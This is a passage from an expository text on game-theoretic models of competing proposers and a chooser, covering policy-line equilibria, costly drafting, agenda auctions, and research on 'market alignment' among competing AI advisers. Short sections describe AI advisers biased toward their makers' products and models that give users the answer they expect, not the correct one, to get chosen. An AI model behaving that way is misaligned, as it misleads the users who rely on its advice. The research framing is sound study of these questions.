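The effect also continued after communication ended. Six other groups of four firms exchanged messages in the first part of the experiment but could not in the second. Their average price in the second part was 67.0, compared with 6.0 in the groups of four that had not yet talked, although the results varied a lot between groups. Other groups that never talked had an average price of 5.7 in the second part, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference. Rival proposers may therefore keep to an understanding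 they reached earlier, even after a chooser stops them from communicating.

### Offers that are only numbers

In all these experiments, an offer was a single number, so anyone could see which was best. But Fischbacher and colleagues' explanation still relies partly on choosers who sometimes pick the lower offer. If choosers make more such mistakes with long contracts, proposers will have less reason to improve their terms. The near-complete transfer of surplus in Roth and colleagues' markets may therefore not extend to offers that are harder to rank.

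The buyers also gained only from winning. A buyer who offered 990 and lost to an offer of 995 earned nothing from that round. The results may therefore not carry over to proposers that care about the outcome even when they lose, such as two lobby groups with similar bills.

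## What if the proposers care about the outcome and not about being chosen?

An *outcome-motivated proposer*, such as a lobby group, cares about the outcome and not whose draft produced it. It has a reason to outbid a rival only if the rival's draft would lead to an outcome it likes less, so the effect of competition depends on what the rivals want.

### Four cases on the policy line

In the earlier example, the chooser's ideal was 0, the status quo was −3, and a lone proposer with an ideal of 5 moved policy to 3. The chooser accepts anything from −3 to 3. If it has several drafts, it takes the one closest to 0. Now suppose there is a second proposer, and each proposer wants policy as close as possible to its own ideal.

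If the proposers' ideals are 5 and 4, both offer 3. The chooser would prefer 2, but neither proposer will offer it because it is further than 3 from both their ideals. The second proposer therefore doesn't help the chooser, and adding ten more with ideals above 3 wouldn't either.

If the proposers' ideals are 5 and 2, the result is 2. The proposer at 2 offers its own ideal, and the proposer at 5 can't improve on that, because any draft above 2 loses and a draft below 2 would leave it worse off. The chooser gains one step compared with the status quo. But the proposer at 2 would have offered 2 even without a rival, so the chooser benefits from having a moderate proposer, not from the competition.

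If the ideals are 5 and −2, each proposer moves toward 0 to beat the other. Suppose the proposer at 5 starts by offering 3. The other offers −2 and wins, which leaves the first proposer 7 steps from its ideal. It can reduce that to 3.1 steps by offering 1.9. The other replies with −1.8, and so on. At any policy except 0, one of the two can gain by offering something slightly closer to 0 on its own side, so they end at 0. Proposers with far more extreme ideals, such as 50 and −40, would also end at 0.

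In the fourth case the ideals are again 5 and 4, but a proposer also receives a fixed prize, such as a fee or an office, if the chooser picks its draft. If both offer 3, each has an even chance of the prize. A proposer that moves to 2.99 shifts the outcome only a hundredth of a step further from its ideal and gets the prize for certain. The same is true at every policy above 0, so both end up offering 0.

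| Proposers' ideals | Prize for being chosen? | Outcome | Chooser's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | No | 3 | 0 |
| 5 and 4 | No | 3 | 0 |
| 5 and 2 | No | 2 | 1 |
| 5 and −2 | No | 0 | 3 |
| 5 and 4 | Yes | 0 | 3 |

The prize can be tiny. If it is worth a tenth of a step, each proposer expects to gain 0.05 of a step from it but loses 3 steps of policy compared with both staying at 3, so both would be better off with no prize. But a tiny prize works only if proposers can make tiny changes to their drafts. If drafts could move only in whole steps, a proposer who went from 3 to 2 would lose one step of policy to raise the chance of winning from a half to certainty, so the prize would have to be worth more than two steps to justify the move.

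The status quo also matters in only some of these cases. If it were −1 instead of −3, the proposers at 5 and 4 would offer 1. The proposers at 5 and −2 would end at 0 with either status quo.

The results for proposers at 5 and 4 and at 5 and 2 leave out some other Nash equilibria. If the proposers at 5 and 4 both offered 1, neither could do better alone, since a higher offer would lose to the rival's 1 and a lower one would make policy worse for both. But neither has a good reason to offer 1. An offer is *weakly dominated* if some other offer never leaves the proposer worse off, whatever the rival does, and sometimes leaves it better off. For these two proposers, −1 is weakly dominated by 1, which the chooser likes just as much and both proposers like more, and every other negative offer is weakly dominated too. Once both proposers rule those out, 1 is weakly dominated by 3, because offering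 3 can never lead to a lower policy than offering 1 and may lead to a higher one. Setting aside weakly dominated offers in this way leaves only the outcomes in the table. The other two cases don't need this step.

### Where the argument comes from

Political scientists worked out this logic for elections, where candidates are the proposers and voters are the chooser. In 1957 Anthony Downs assumed that candidates care only about winning, which brings both to the median voter's ideal. Donald Wittman later studied candidates who care about policy, and in 1985 Randall Calvert showed that they still converge on the median when policies lie on a single line. Duggan and Fey (2004), in *Electoral Competition with Policy-Motivated Candidates*, describe the exception, in which there is one voter, both candidates' ideals are on the same side of the voter's, and policy can stop at the nearer candidate's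 ideal. They also show that adding any fixed benefit from winning restores convergence.

Candidates who care about policy move apart again when they are unsure how people will vote. Suppose the proposers' ideals are 5 and −5, and the chooser's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If each proposer minimises the average distance between the outcome and its own ideal, the stable offers are 1 and −1. If the proposer offering 1 moved to 0, it would win three times in four instead of half the time, but the average outcome would fall from 0 to −0.25, further from its ideal of 5. This particular gap doesn't hurt the chooser, because it can pick the nearer offer and ends up on average 0.5 from its ideal, the same as if both proposers had offered 0.

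The theory predicts less when the chooser is a group that votes on several issues at once. Duggan and Fey prove that with three or more dimensions of policy, two candidates who want to move policy in different directions almost never have a stable pair of positions. Stability would require voters to pair off with exactly opposite wishes. A single chooser avoids this problem because it prefers its own ideal to every other policy.

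### More than one dimension

Most drafts settle several questions at once, so it is not obvious what it means for rivals to be on opposite sides of the chooser. One common assumption gives a clear answer. Suppose each party's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and its own ideal. Let x be the policy, p_i the ideal of proposer i, and w_i a set of weights that are zero or more and add up to 1. Then

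Σ w_i × |x − p_i|² = |x − p|² + a constant

where p is the weighted average of the proposers' ideals. The weighted sum of the proposers' losses therefore behaves like the loss of a single party whose ideal is p. It matches the chooser's loss, up to a constant, exactly when some weighted average of the proposers' ideals equals the chooser's ideal.

The set of all such averages is called the *convex hull* of the ideals. On a line, it is the interval between the outermost ideals. On a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. For proposers at 5 and −2, weights of 2/7 and 5/7 give an average of 0, and the weighted sum of their losses is x² + 10, which differs from the chooser's loss of x² only by a constant. For proposers at 5 and 4, every average lies between 4 and 5, so no weights give 0.

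If the chooser's ideal is inside the hull, competition brings policy to that ideal. Suppose policy were somewhere else. Moving it to the chooser's ideal would reduce the chooser's loss and therefore the weighted sum of the proposers' losses. At least one proposer would be better off, and that proposer could bring about the move by offering the chooser's ideal.

Competition leads to the chooser's ideal if that ideal is inside the hull of the proposers' ideals, but this condition is not always necessary. Suppose a law covers two issues and the chooser wants 0 on both. Proposer A wants 5 on the first issue and 0 on the second, and proposer B wants the reverse. The chooser is outside the hull, because no weighted average of the proposers' ideals gives 0 on both issues. But if A offers 3 and 0, which is 5.8 units from B's ideal, B can win with 0 and 2.9, which is only 2.1 units from it. A then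 has the same reason to undercut B, and they end at the chooser's ideal. Calvert's result covers this case too. If preferences depend only on distance, two rivals converge on the chooser's ideal unless their own ideals lie in exactly the same direction from it. But if the directions are nearly the same, each round of undercutting gains a proposer very little, and even the small effort of redrafting might stop the process early.

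### Market alignment

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI systems. The proposers are companies that each release a model, and the chooser is a user who needs advice before acting. Each company's "draft" is its model's whole way of responding to questions. The companies are outcome-motivated because each cares about what the user does, such as which product the user buys, and not about whose model gave the advice.

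Let a be the user's action and y the true state of the world, which the user does not know. The user's utility is u(a, y), company i's is U_i(a, y), and both range from 0 to 1. The companies satisfy *market alignment* with error ε if there are non-negative weights w_i, adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ w_i × U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In other words, some weighted average of the companies' preferences nearly equals the user's preferences. No single company has to come close. The user doesn't need to know the weights either, since the condition requires only that they exist.

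Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who asks AI models how to treat a patient. Drug companies built or sponsored the models, so each model favours good treatment but also its own company's drug. The table shows made-up numbers for one patient, where each company values a prescription of its own drug at an extra 0.3.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's utility | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
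| Company A's utility | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Company B's utility | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Company C's utility | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average of the companies | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Drug B is best for the patient, but company A's model on its own would recommend drug A, and company C's would recommend drug C. The three companies' average utility is always 0.1 above the doctor's, so market alignment holds with no error. The biases cancel because each drug has one maker and every maker has a model in the market.

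A bias that all the companies share does not cancel out. Suppose the doctor could also prescribe nothing, and every company values any prescription 0.2 more than the doctor does. Every weighted average then includes the same 0.2, so the error is at least 0.1, and adding a fourth company with the same bias would not reduce it. These companies resemble the proposers at 5 and 4, who both wanted policy on the same side of the chooser.

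### Why the user loses at most twice the error

The simplest of the games in Collina and colleagues has the user rely on a single model:

1. Each company commits to a model.
2. The user evaluates all the models and picks the one that gives the best results on average.
3. The user consults that model and acts.
4. Everyone's payoff depends on the action and the true state, including the payoffs of companies whose models the user did not pick.

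Let V be the user's average utility from a perfectly aligned model, meaning one that a company with exactly the user's preferences would release. Their Theorem 6 states that the user gets at least V − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium. The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that the user gets some lower amount, E.

Any company could replace its model with the perfectly aligned one, and the user would pick it because V is higher than E. Since the companies are in equilibrium, none of them gains from this switch, so each is at least as well off with the current outcome. Any weighted average of their utilities is therefore no higher after the switch than before it. By market alignment, that average is at least V − c − ε after the switch and at most E − c + ε before it. Therefore V − c − ε ≤ E − c + ε, so E is at least V − 2ε.

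When the user's preferences are exactly an average of the companies' preferences, the argument is the same as the one for policies inside the hull. If every company prefers the current outcome to the aligned one, so does the user. If that average is off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the user might lose up to 0.1.

The proof requires every company to be able to build the aligned model, so it assumes the companies have the same information. It also assumes that companies commit to a model before the user chooses, which fits current models with fixed weights better than it fits agents that keep changing as they work. The user has to judge correctly which model is best and make the best use of its advice. The companies have to reach an equilibrium, although computing one is hard even in simpler games. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that these last two assumptions are demanding for both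 the user and the companies.

### Asking every model

A user might instead consult all the models before acting. Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for this case, as long as a perfectly aligned model could teach the user exactly which action is best. Without some such condition, the result might depend on which company switched to the aligned model, because the user would combine its advice with that of the remaining companies, which would differ in each case.

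A courtroom example also shows why companies have to take their rivals into account. A judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor gains only from convictions and a defence lawyer only from acquittals, but both gain more when the verdict is correct. The two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so market alignment holds exactly.

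If each adviser ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent and half the time when the defendant is guilty. After that report, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and the judge, who breaks ties in favour of acquittal, acquits. The judge averages 5/3, compared with 2 for always being right. Convicting everyone without advice would also average 5/3, so having two advisers with opposite biases doesn't help the judge here. A prosecutor who took the defence's strategy into account would do better by revealing the evidence of guilt, and in equilibrium the judge gets 2.

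A third version of the theorem covers a less calculating user, who reports honest beliefs during each conversation and then chooses with some errors, as in the quantal response model. This version needs only approximate learning, but with 10 possible actions, the published bounds would require about 300 trillion rounds of conversation to ensure that the user's estimates are within 0.1 nine times in ten. Real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't show this.

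### Does a weighted average match the user?

One reason to expect market alignment is that developers may all be trying to match the user's utility but making different errors. If each model's utility equals the user's plus an independent random error, the errors tend to cancel when many models are averaged. Collina and colleagues calculate how many models this takes. With 10 actions and 100 states, about 530 models are enough to reduce the error to 0.1 with 95% probability, and the user could still lose 0.2. This argument alone is therefore not enough to expect alignment in a market with half a dozen developers.

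Collina and colleagues then tested whether weighted averages do better in practice. The first test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The "user" was the language model GPT-4.1-mini, instructed to judge each scenario as an ordinary person with common sense would. The 100 advisers were the same model with reworded versions of those instructions. In the second test, 100 such advisers rated films from the MovieLens dataset, and the target was the average rating from human viewers. In both tests, the researchers fitted the weights on one part of the data and measured the error on another.

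| Reduction in error, compared with the best single adviser | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Best non-negative weights | 52% | 75% |
| Best non-negative weights that add up to 1 | 52% | 71% |

A simple average of the 100 advisers did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single adviser. It would have worked well if the advisers' errors had been independent noise around the right answer, so this result is evidence against that. The theorem doesn't require a simple average, though, and good weights did exist. The best non-negative combination used about 18 advisers on ETHICS and about 26 on MovieLens.

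These percentages refer to the average squared error. A 52% cut in squared error reduces the typical error by about 31%, and a 75% cut reduces it by half. But the theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and states, which could remain high even if the average fell a lot.

The bigger limitation is that the 100 advisers were all prompts to one model. On ETHICS, the target came from that model too, so the test showed that a mixture of reworded prompts can come close to the original prompt. Collina and colleagues repeated both tests with more varied advisers, based on six characters such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films, and got similar results. These were still prompts to a single model rather than products of companies with different interests.

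A third test compared nine language models with real people's answers to Pew Research opinion surveys in the United States. The researchers sampled 50 respondents from each of four surveys and tried to match each person's answers with a weighted combination of the models' answers. The best combination with non-negative weights consistently came closer than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models. This is better evidence about real models than the tests with prompts, but it covers opinions and does not measure what companies want users to do.

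### Simulated competition

None of those tests involved competition, so Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one model, using small markets with up to six advisers. Each adviser starts with the advice it would give if it had no rivals, and the user picks the best. The other advisers then take turns offering advice that both they and the user prefer to the current advice, until no adviser can.

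One of their invented markets shows how this can work. In each of its three situations, the user gets 0.92 from the best action and 0.78 from a compromise that gives each of the five advisers 0.70. In situation 1, the best action gives adviser 1 a payoff of 0.95 and the other advisers only 0.10. The best action favors adviser 2 in the same way in situation 2, and adviser 3 in situation 3. If the three situations are equally likely, competition can go as follows.

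| Adviser the user picks | Situations where it recommends the best action | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.92 |

In the other situations, the adviser recommends the compromise. Each new offer adds the best action in the situation that its own adviser cares about most. In the end, the user gets the best possible result, while advisers 1, 2 and 3 average 0.38 each and the other two get 0.10. All five would have preferred the compromise throughout.

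Market alignment fails badly in this example. To reproduce the user's preference for the best action over the compromise in the first situation, a weighted average would have to put more than 70% of its weight on adviser 1. The other two situations require the same for advisers 2 and 3, and no set of weights can meet all three requirements. Competition still works, for much the same reason it worked with the two proposers who cared about different parts of a law.

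In every simulated market, the user did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, which is a check on the calculations. More informatively, the user usually did better than the bound, although in a few markets the user only matched it. The user also tended to do better in markets with lower alignment error. Going from one adviser to two made a significant difference in most cases, so a small market can bring some of the benefit. The conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition does not always help when the condition fails.

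### Many users with different wishes

A company usually serves many users who don't all want the same thing. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to this case in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* and find that the result depends on whether companies can treat users differently.

If each company can offer every user a different model, competition works separately for each user. The paper assumes that a company's utility is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's utility is close to a non-negative combination of the matching parts across companies. Every user then does nearly as well as they would with an aligned model. Only some companies need to satisfy the condition, so companies with unhelpful aims can enter the market without weakening the guarantee. Adding a user with unusual preferences doesn't weaken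 it for existing users either.

Competition can fail completely if each company must offer the same model to everyone, as with a model that anybody can download. Suppose there are two companies and two users, and both companies know a fact that would help both users. Company 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 acts on the fact and 2/3 if user 2 stays uninformed and does nothing. Company 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. If neither company reveals anything, each gets 2/3. A company that released an informative model would inform both users and get only 1/3, so neither company releases one. The users can then be left with almost nothing.

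With separate models, company 1 could inform only user 1, and company 2 could inform only user 2. Each has a reason to do so, and both users end up informed. Each company then gets 1/3, less than when both stayed silent.

A guarantee also holds for companies that must offer everyone the same model, but it needs a stronger condition. Some of the companies' utilities must be close to non-negative combinations of the users' utilities, and each user's utility must have positive weight in at least one of these combinations. The guarantee holds if those companies can reveal everything they know, but it is less robust. In one example, adding a second user reduces the first user's utility from 1 to 2/3.

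This follow-up also drops the assumption that all companies have the same information. The guarantee then compares the user's result with an aligned model that uses only the information shared by all the companies that satisfy the condition. If one company knows far more than the others, the theorem doesn't ensure that the user benefits from the extra knowledge, which resembles the second-best rule.

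*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies the opposite extreme, a single misaligned adviser with no competitors. The user wants to make a series of yes-or-no choices correctly, while the adviser wants as many "yes" choices as possible. The paper proves a lower limit on how well the user does, which gives a baseline for judging how much competing advisers would add.

### When advisers also want to be chosen

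AI companies earn money when people use their models, so the companies care partly about being chosen. On the policy line, even a tiny prize for being chosen brought both proposers to the chooser's ideal, 0. But that chooser could see exactly how far each draft was from 0. If the chooser judges drafts by something other than their real value, the prize rewards that instead.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) models an AI system that gains 1 if a person chooses its answer, plus some multiple of the person's own utility. If the person thinks the correct answer is unlikely, a lone system that puts little weight on the person's welfare may do better by giving the answer the person thinks most probable. The paper suggests only that competition "may" help.

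However, *Moloch's Bargain* (El, 2025) found that optimising language models for market success when they compete for audiences can systematically erode their alignment.

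## What if drafting a proposal, or getting it onto the agenda, is costly?

So far we have assumed that drafting a proposal requires no resources and that every draft reaches the chooser. In practice, a serious proposal takes staff, research and time, and the proposer usually commits these before it knows whether anyone will adopt the result. The proposer may also have to compete for a place on the agenda.

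### Why a rival may stay out

Suppose again that A and B can each create 100 units with the chooser, but that taking part now costs 5. A has already paid and B has not. If B also pays, the two bid against each other until the chooser gets all 100 units, and B loses the 5 it paid. B therefore stays out, and A offers the chooser 1 and keeps 99. B would stay out even if taking part cost only a tenth of a unit.

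A better proposer would still enter. If A could create 70 units and B could create 100, B would expect to keep 30 under the second-best rule, so it would enter at any cost below 30. The chooser would get 70. But next time A would expect to lose, so it would not enter, and the chooser would no longer have the rival offer that made B give up 70.

The damage is smaller if A and B decide at the same moment. In the stable outcome where they behave alike, each takes part with probability 95%. A proposer who takes part then has a 5% chance of being alone and keeping all 100 units, which is worth exactly the 5 units that taking part costs. Both take part about 90% of the time, so the chooser averages about 90 units. If taking part cost 50, each would do so half the time and the chooser would average 25. A small fixed cost therefore does the most harm when the others can see that one proposer is already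 in place before they decide.

The chooser can bring in a rival by promising 5 units to whichever proposer loses. This weakens the bidding slightly, because a proposer would now rather lose and collect 5 than win and keep less than 5. Offers stop at 95, so after paying the loser 5, the chooser has 90 units instead of 1, even though it has in effect paid for both drafts. If B could create only 70 units, offers would stop at 65 and the chooser would end with 60.

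These payments have to cover the cost of a serious draft without making it profitable to lose, or they will attract proposers who want only the payment. It also matters who can collect them. Paramount promised a fee to Viacom alone if its bid lost, and a winning rival would have borne the cost, so the fee discouraged competition.

### Drafts that take work to make good

A proposer that cares about the outcome has another reason to pay for a draft, because losing means living with its rival's policy. Hirsch and Shotts (2015), in *Competitive Policy Development*, study proposers of this kind. Each draft in their model has an ideology y, which is its position on the policy line, and a quality q, which is zero or more. Quality covers whatever everyone values, such as lower costs or competent administration. With the chooser's ideal at 0, the payoffs are:

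- Chooser: q − y²
- Proposer with ideal x: q − (x − y)², minus α for each unit of quality it builds itself

The cost α is greater than 1, so nobody builds quality for its own sake. A proposer bears this cost up front, whether or not the chooser picks its draft, and cannot move quality from one draft to another. An earlier version of the paper, *Competitive Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts 2013), gives the example that knowing how to design a good school voucher programme does not help anyone improve public schools.

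This chooser is freer than those in earlier sections because it can adopt any policy on the line if it accepts zero quality. It can always choose its own ideal, which is worth 0 to it, so the proposer's power comes only from being able to develop a proposal that the chooser values more than that.

A lone proposer with an ideal of 1 and a cost of 2 must add at least y² of quality to get a policy at y accepted, because the chooser needs that much to make up for its loss on ideology. The proposer's gain over leaving policy at 0 is then 2y − 2y². This is largest at y = 0.5, so the proposer offers y = 0.5 with q = 0.25 and gains 0.5. The chooser gets 0.25 − 0.5² = 0, the same as before, because the added quality only offsets its loss from the policy's move.

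### Why rivals choose their drafts at random

Now a second proposer enters, with an ideal of −1 and the same cost. If the first still offered 0.5 with quality of 0.25, the second could win with a draft at 0 and a little quality. But no pair of fixed drafts is stable. A proposer that knew it would lose would draft nothing. The winner would then return to the draft it would offer alone, which the other could easily beat. If the two drafts tied, either proposer could win by adding a little quality.

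The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, in which each proposer picks its draft at random in a way its rival cannot exploit. Here each picks a distance from the chooser's ideal between 0 and 0.5, with every distance equally likely, and adds more quality the greater the distance.

| Distance from chooser's ideal | Quality from a lone proposer | Quality with a rival | Chance of winning | Chooser's gain if it wins |
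|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 20% | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 50% | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 100% | 0.77 |

The drafts furthest from the chooser's ideal are the best ones for the chooser. Moving policy is worth the effort only if the draft is likely to win, and only a high-quality draft is likely to win, so quality rises with distance. In this evenly matched contest, the chooser always picks the more extreme draft. An observer who looked only at ideology might wrongly conclude that the chooser had extreme tastes.

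The chooser gains about 0.35 on average, but both proposers do badly.

| Average payoff | Nobody drafts | Only the proposer at 1 drafts | Both compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Proposer at 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.27 |
| Proposer at −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.27 |

Each proposer would prefer that neither could draft, because both spend resources on quality and the quality of the losing draft is wasted. The simple sum of the three parties' payoffs is slightly lower under competition than with no drafting, but higher than with a lone proposer.

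### More opposed proposers and cheaper drafting

If the two ideals were 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, the chooser's average gain would rise from 0.35 to 1.40. Proposers with more extreme ideals invest more because they have more to gain from moving policy and more to lose if the rival moves it. Without a rival, extremism would not help the chooser, because a lone proposer always leaves the chooser with no gain.

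A second proposer that shared the chooser's ideal policy would not help the chooser. It has no wish to move policy, and improving a proposal's quality takes more effort than the improvement is worth to it, so it drafts nothing and the other acts as a lone proposer. When proposals differed only in their position on the policy line, a moderate proposer helped the chooser by offering a moderate draft. Here the chooser can already have a moderate policy, so it needs a proposer willing to put effort into a high-quality one.

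Adding more proposers may not help either. Hirsch and Shotts note in the 2013 version that if all proposers have the same costs, there is always an equilibrium in which only the two most extreme proposers draft anything.

Cheaper drafting helps the chooser, even though it also leads to more extreme policies. The next table keeps the ideals at 1 and −1.

| Cost of a unit of quality | Average distance of the adopted policy | Chooser's average gain | Each proposer's payoff |
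|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −1.24 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.35 | −1.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.73 | −1.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.96 | −0.69 |

Lower costs save proposers effort on each unit of quality but also intensify the contest between them. When costs start high, the second effect is stronger and a subsidy leaves proposers slightly worse off, but when costs are low, the saving outweighs it. Proposers prefer competing to nobody drafting, which gives each of them −1, only when a unit of quality costs less than about 1.25. They may therefore oppose a drafting subsidy that would benefit the chooser.

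### When one side almost never drafts

Competing proposers are rarely evenly matched in practice. Hirsch (2024), in *Productive Policy Competition and Asymmetric Extremism*, solves the model for proposers with different ideals and costs. In the following examples, both proposers have a cost of 2, and one has an ideal of −1 while the other's ideal moves further away.

| Ideal of the more extreme proposer | Chance that the moderate one drafts anything | Chooser's average gain |
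|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 7% | 3.13 |

In the last row the chooser nearly always receives a single draft, from a proposer with extreme aims, and does about nine times as well as in the even contest.

This differs from the usual result in an all-pay contest, where every competitor spends effort but only the winner gets the prize. In the standard version, the prize is fixed, and a weak competitor facing a strong one cuts its effort, which hurts whoever benefits from that effort. Hirsch's moderate proposer also pulls back, but its withdrawal changes the extreme proposer's incentives. If the extreme proposer felt safe, it would push policy further, which would give the moderate one a stronger reason to return. To keep its rival out, the extreme proposer has to produce a draft that is hard to beat. The effect disappears if a losing proposer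 does not care which policy it loses to.

Differences in skill work in much the same way. Suppose the ideals are 1 and −1, the weaker side's cost is 2, and the stronger side's cost falls almost to 1. The weaker side then almost never drafts, but the chooser's average gain rises to about 0.73. If the weaker side's cost were 3, the gain would be only about 0.42, so a proposer's skill affects the chooser's gain even when that proposer hardly ever drafts. The chooser also depended on the weaker proposer under the second-best rule, but there it gained nothing when the stronger one improved.

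The effect of an imbalance between proposers depends on its source. Hirsch and Shotts prove in the 2013 version that the chooser's gain shrinks to zero if the weaker side becomes very moderate or finds quality very hard to produce. A strong proposer can improve the outcome for the chooser, but only if its opponent could still write a credible draft.

That threat is easy to maintain because these models have no fixed cost of taking part. A proposer can always answer a poor draft with a policy at the chooser's ideal and a little quality. If taking part had a large fixed cost, the rarely seen rival might no longer be a threat, and the dominant proposer could again leave the chooser with nothing.

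Each proposer has to agree with the chooser about what counts as quality, but need not value quality in a rival's proposal. On an issue such as abortion, one side may regard a well-run version of the other side's policy as worse than a badly run one. In the even contest, this aversion makes competition more intense and helps the chooser more, and Hirsch expects the same in uneven ones. The results could fail if sabotaging a rival's draft took much less effort than improving one's own.

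### Veto players and missing rivals

*Policy-Development Monopolies* (Hirsch and Shotts 2015) considers three remedies for a drafting monopoly. One is to encourage proposers with different preferences. Another is for the chooser to develop its own drafting capacity, so that a monopolist has to match whatever the chooser could produce alone. The third is to give the decision to somebody whose preferences counterbalance the monopolist's.

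Giving such a person a veto can have a similar effect. Hirsch and Shotts (2015), in *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship*, add people who can block a change but cannot choose among drafts. Take the lone proposer with an ideal of 1 and a cost of 2, keep the status quo at 0, and add a veto player with an ideal of −0.5. The veto player dislikes a move to the right more than the chooser does, so the proposer has to offer more quality for a smaller move. It offers y = 0.25 with quality of about 0.31, and the chooser gains 0.25 instead of nothing.

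A veto player can also help the chooser by defending a status quo that the chooser dislikes. Suppose the veto player's ideal and the status quo are both −1. The proposer is so unhappy with the status quo that it offers y = 0, the chooser's ideal policy, with quality of 1. Without the veto player, the chooser would have moved policy to 0 by itself, and the lone proposer would have given it no gain beyond that.

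A veto player on the same side of the chooser as the proposer never helps, because it does not obstruct the moves the proposer wants and may protect a status quo the proposer likes. A veto player on the opposite side can help, but it does harm if quality is so hard to produce that the proposer gives up or offers only a small improvement on a bad status quo.

Hirsch and Shotts also examine two competing proposers with a veto player on each side of the chooser. Their results for this case come from computed examples, not general proofs. When the status quo is near the chooser's ideal, veto players hurt the chooser, because neither proposer is unhappy enough with the status quo to satisfy them and both invest less. When the status quo is far to one side, veto players help the chooser if they are extreme enough. The proposer furthest from the status quo then invests so much to get past the veto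 that its rival has little reason to draft anything, and in some cases never does.

Comparing the winning draft with what the chooser could have had without it is a better test of whether competition works than counting drafts. A single draft may come from a monopolist that leaves the chooser no better off, or from a proposer that had to satisfy a veto player or keep a capable rival out.

### Paying for the right to propose

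Rivals sometimes compete to become the only proposer, for example by lobbying a committee chair or paying for access. *Recognition for sale* (Ali, 2015) models a group dividing a fixed sum. In each round the members bid for the right to propose, and everyone pays their bid, including the losers. The highest bidder proposes a division and the group votes. If the proposal fails, the members bid again in the next round.

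If no single member has a veto, the first proposer takes everything. If a proposal fails, the members hold another auction, and at most one bidder in such an auction expects to come out ahead. The others expect to gain nothing by waiting, so the proposer can leave that one member out and win the other votes by offering almost nothing.

Since the right to propose is worth the whole sum, members spend heavily to get it. Two equally strong bidders competing for 100 units would spend an average of 50 each. What they spend goes to whoever sells the right, or to nobody if the bids are lobbying effort. A member with an advantage can keep some of the surplus. If A could match any bid by spending half as much, A could expect to gain 50.

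Even when every member has a veto, the first proposer takes everything if the members are alike, because none of them expects to gain from waiting. If they differ, the proposer shares with at most one other member. In one of Ali's examples, three members must agree, and each values money in the next round at half of what it is worth now. If either of the two weaker bidders wins the auction, that bidder gives a quarter of the total to the strongest and keeps the rest. As the rounds get closer together, the strongest bidder ends up with almost everything, even when somebody else proposes first.

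Selling the right to propose also discourages members from increasing the surplus they divide. Identical members who expect to spend all their gains on the next auction have no reason to invest in a larger surplus beforehand. Ali finds that limiting how much proposal power is for sale leads to a more equal division.

In Ali's model every voter can bid, so there is no chooser in the sense used here. A chooser that could not bid would face a lone proposer once the auction ended, as in the ultimatum game. It would benefit from the auction only if it sold the right to propose itself. It could then collect about 100 units in bids from two equal rivals, although the winner's proposal would still offer it almost nothing.

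### Competing for time on the agenda

Proposals may also need a place on a crowded agenda. A *gatekeeper* decides which of them reach the chooser, as the Rules Committee does in the US House of Representatives. In *Auctioning off the Agenda*, Čopič and Katz (2012) treat this as an auction in which rivals bid by changing their proposals. In their example, a defence committee wants a military invasion, a health committee wants to pay for care for the poor, and there is time for only one proposal. Each committee would rather have no change than the other's plan. The gatekeeper likes no change best, the invasion second and the health plan last.

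If both committees proposed their plans, the scheduler would pick the invasion. The health committee can prevent this by proposing no change, which the scheduler prefers to the invasion, so policy stays where it is. If the slot went to a committee at random, one of the two plans would go ahead.

The 2007 version of *Auctioning off the Agenda* (Čopič and Katz 2007) shows that this can happen even when the committees want policy to move in the same general direction. Policy has two dimensions and starts at (0, 0). The committees' ideals are (1, 0.5) and (1, 2), and each may propose a change on only one dimension. The scheduler's ideal is (−1, −1), so it prefers the smaller of any two increases. If the first committee proposes an increase of 0.5 on its dimension, the second would rather have an increase of 0.4 on its own, and knows that the scheduler will choose it. The first can reply with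 0.3, and the proposals keep shrinking until policy stays at (0, 0). Both committees would have preferred an increase of 1 on the first dimension, which a scheduler that ignored the content of proposals might have allowed.

Čopič and Katz prove more generally, for a version with quadratic preferences, that for every equilibrium under scheduling that ignores content, there is an equilibrium with competition for slots that the scheduler likes at least as much. They do not prove that every equilibrium with competition is better for the scheduler. The scheduler also does not always benefit from having fewer slots. In an example with four committees, deadlock, which the scheduler wants, is the only possible outcome with three slots, but with two slots an outcome the scheduler likes less is also possible.

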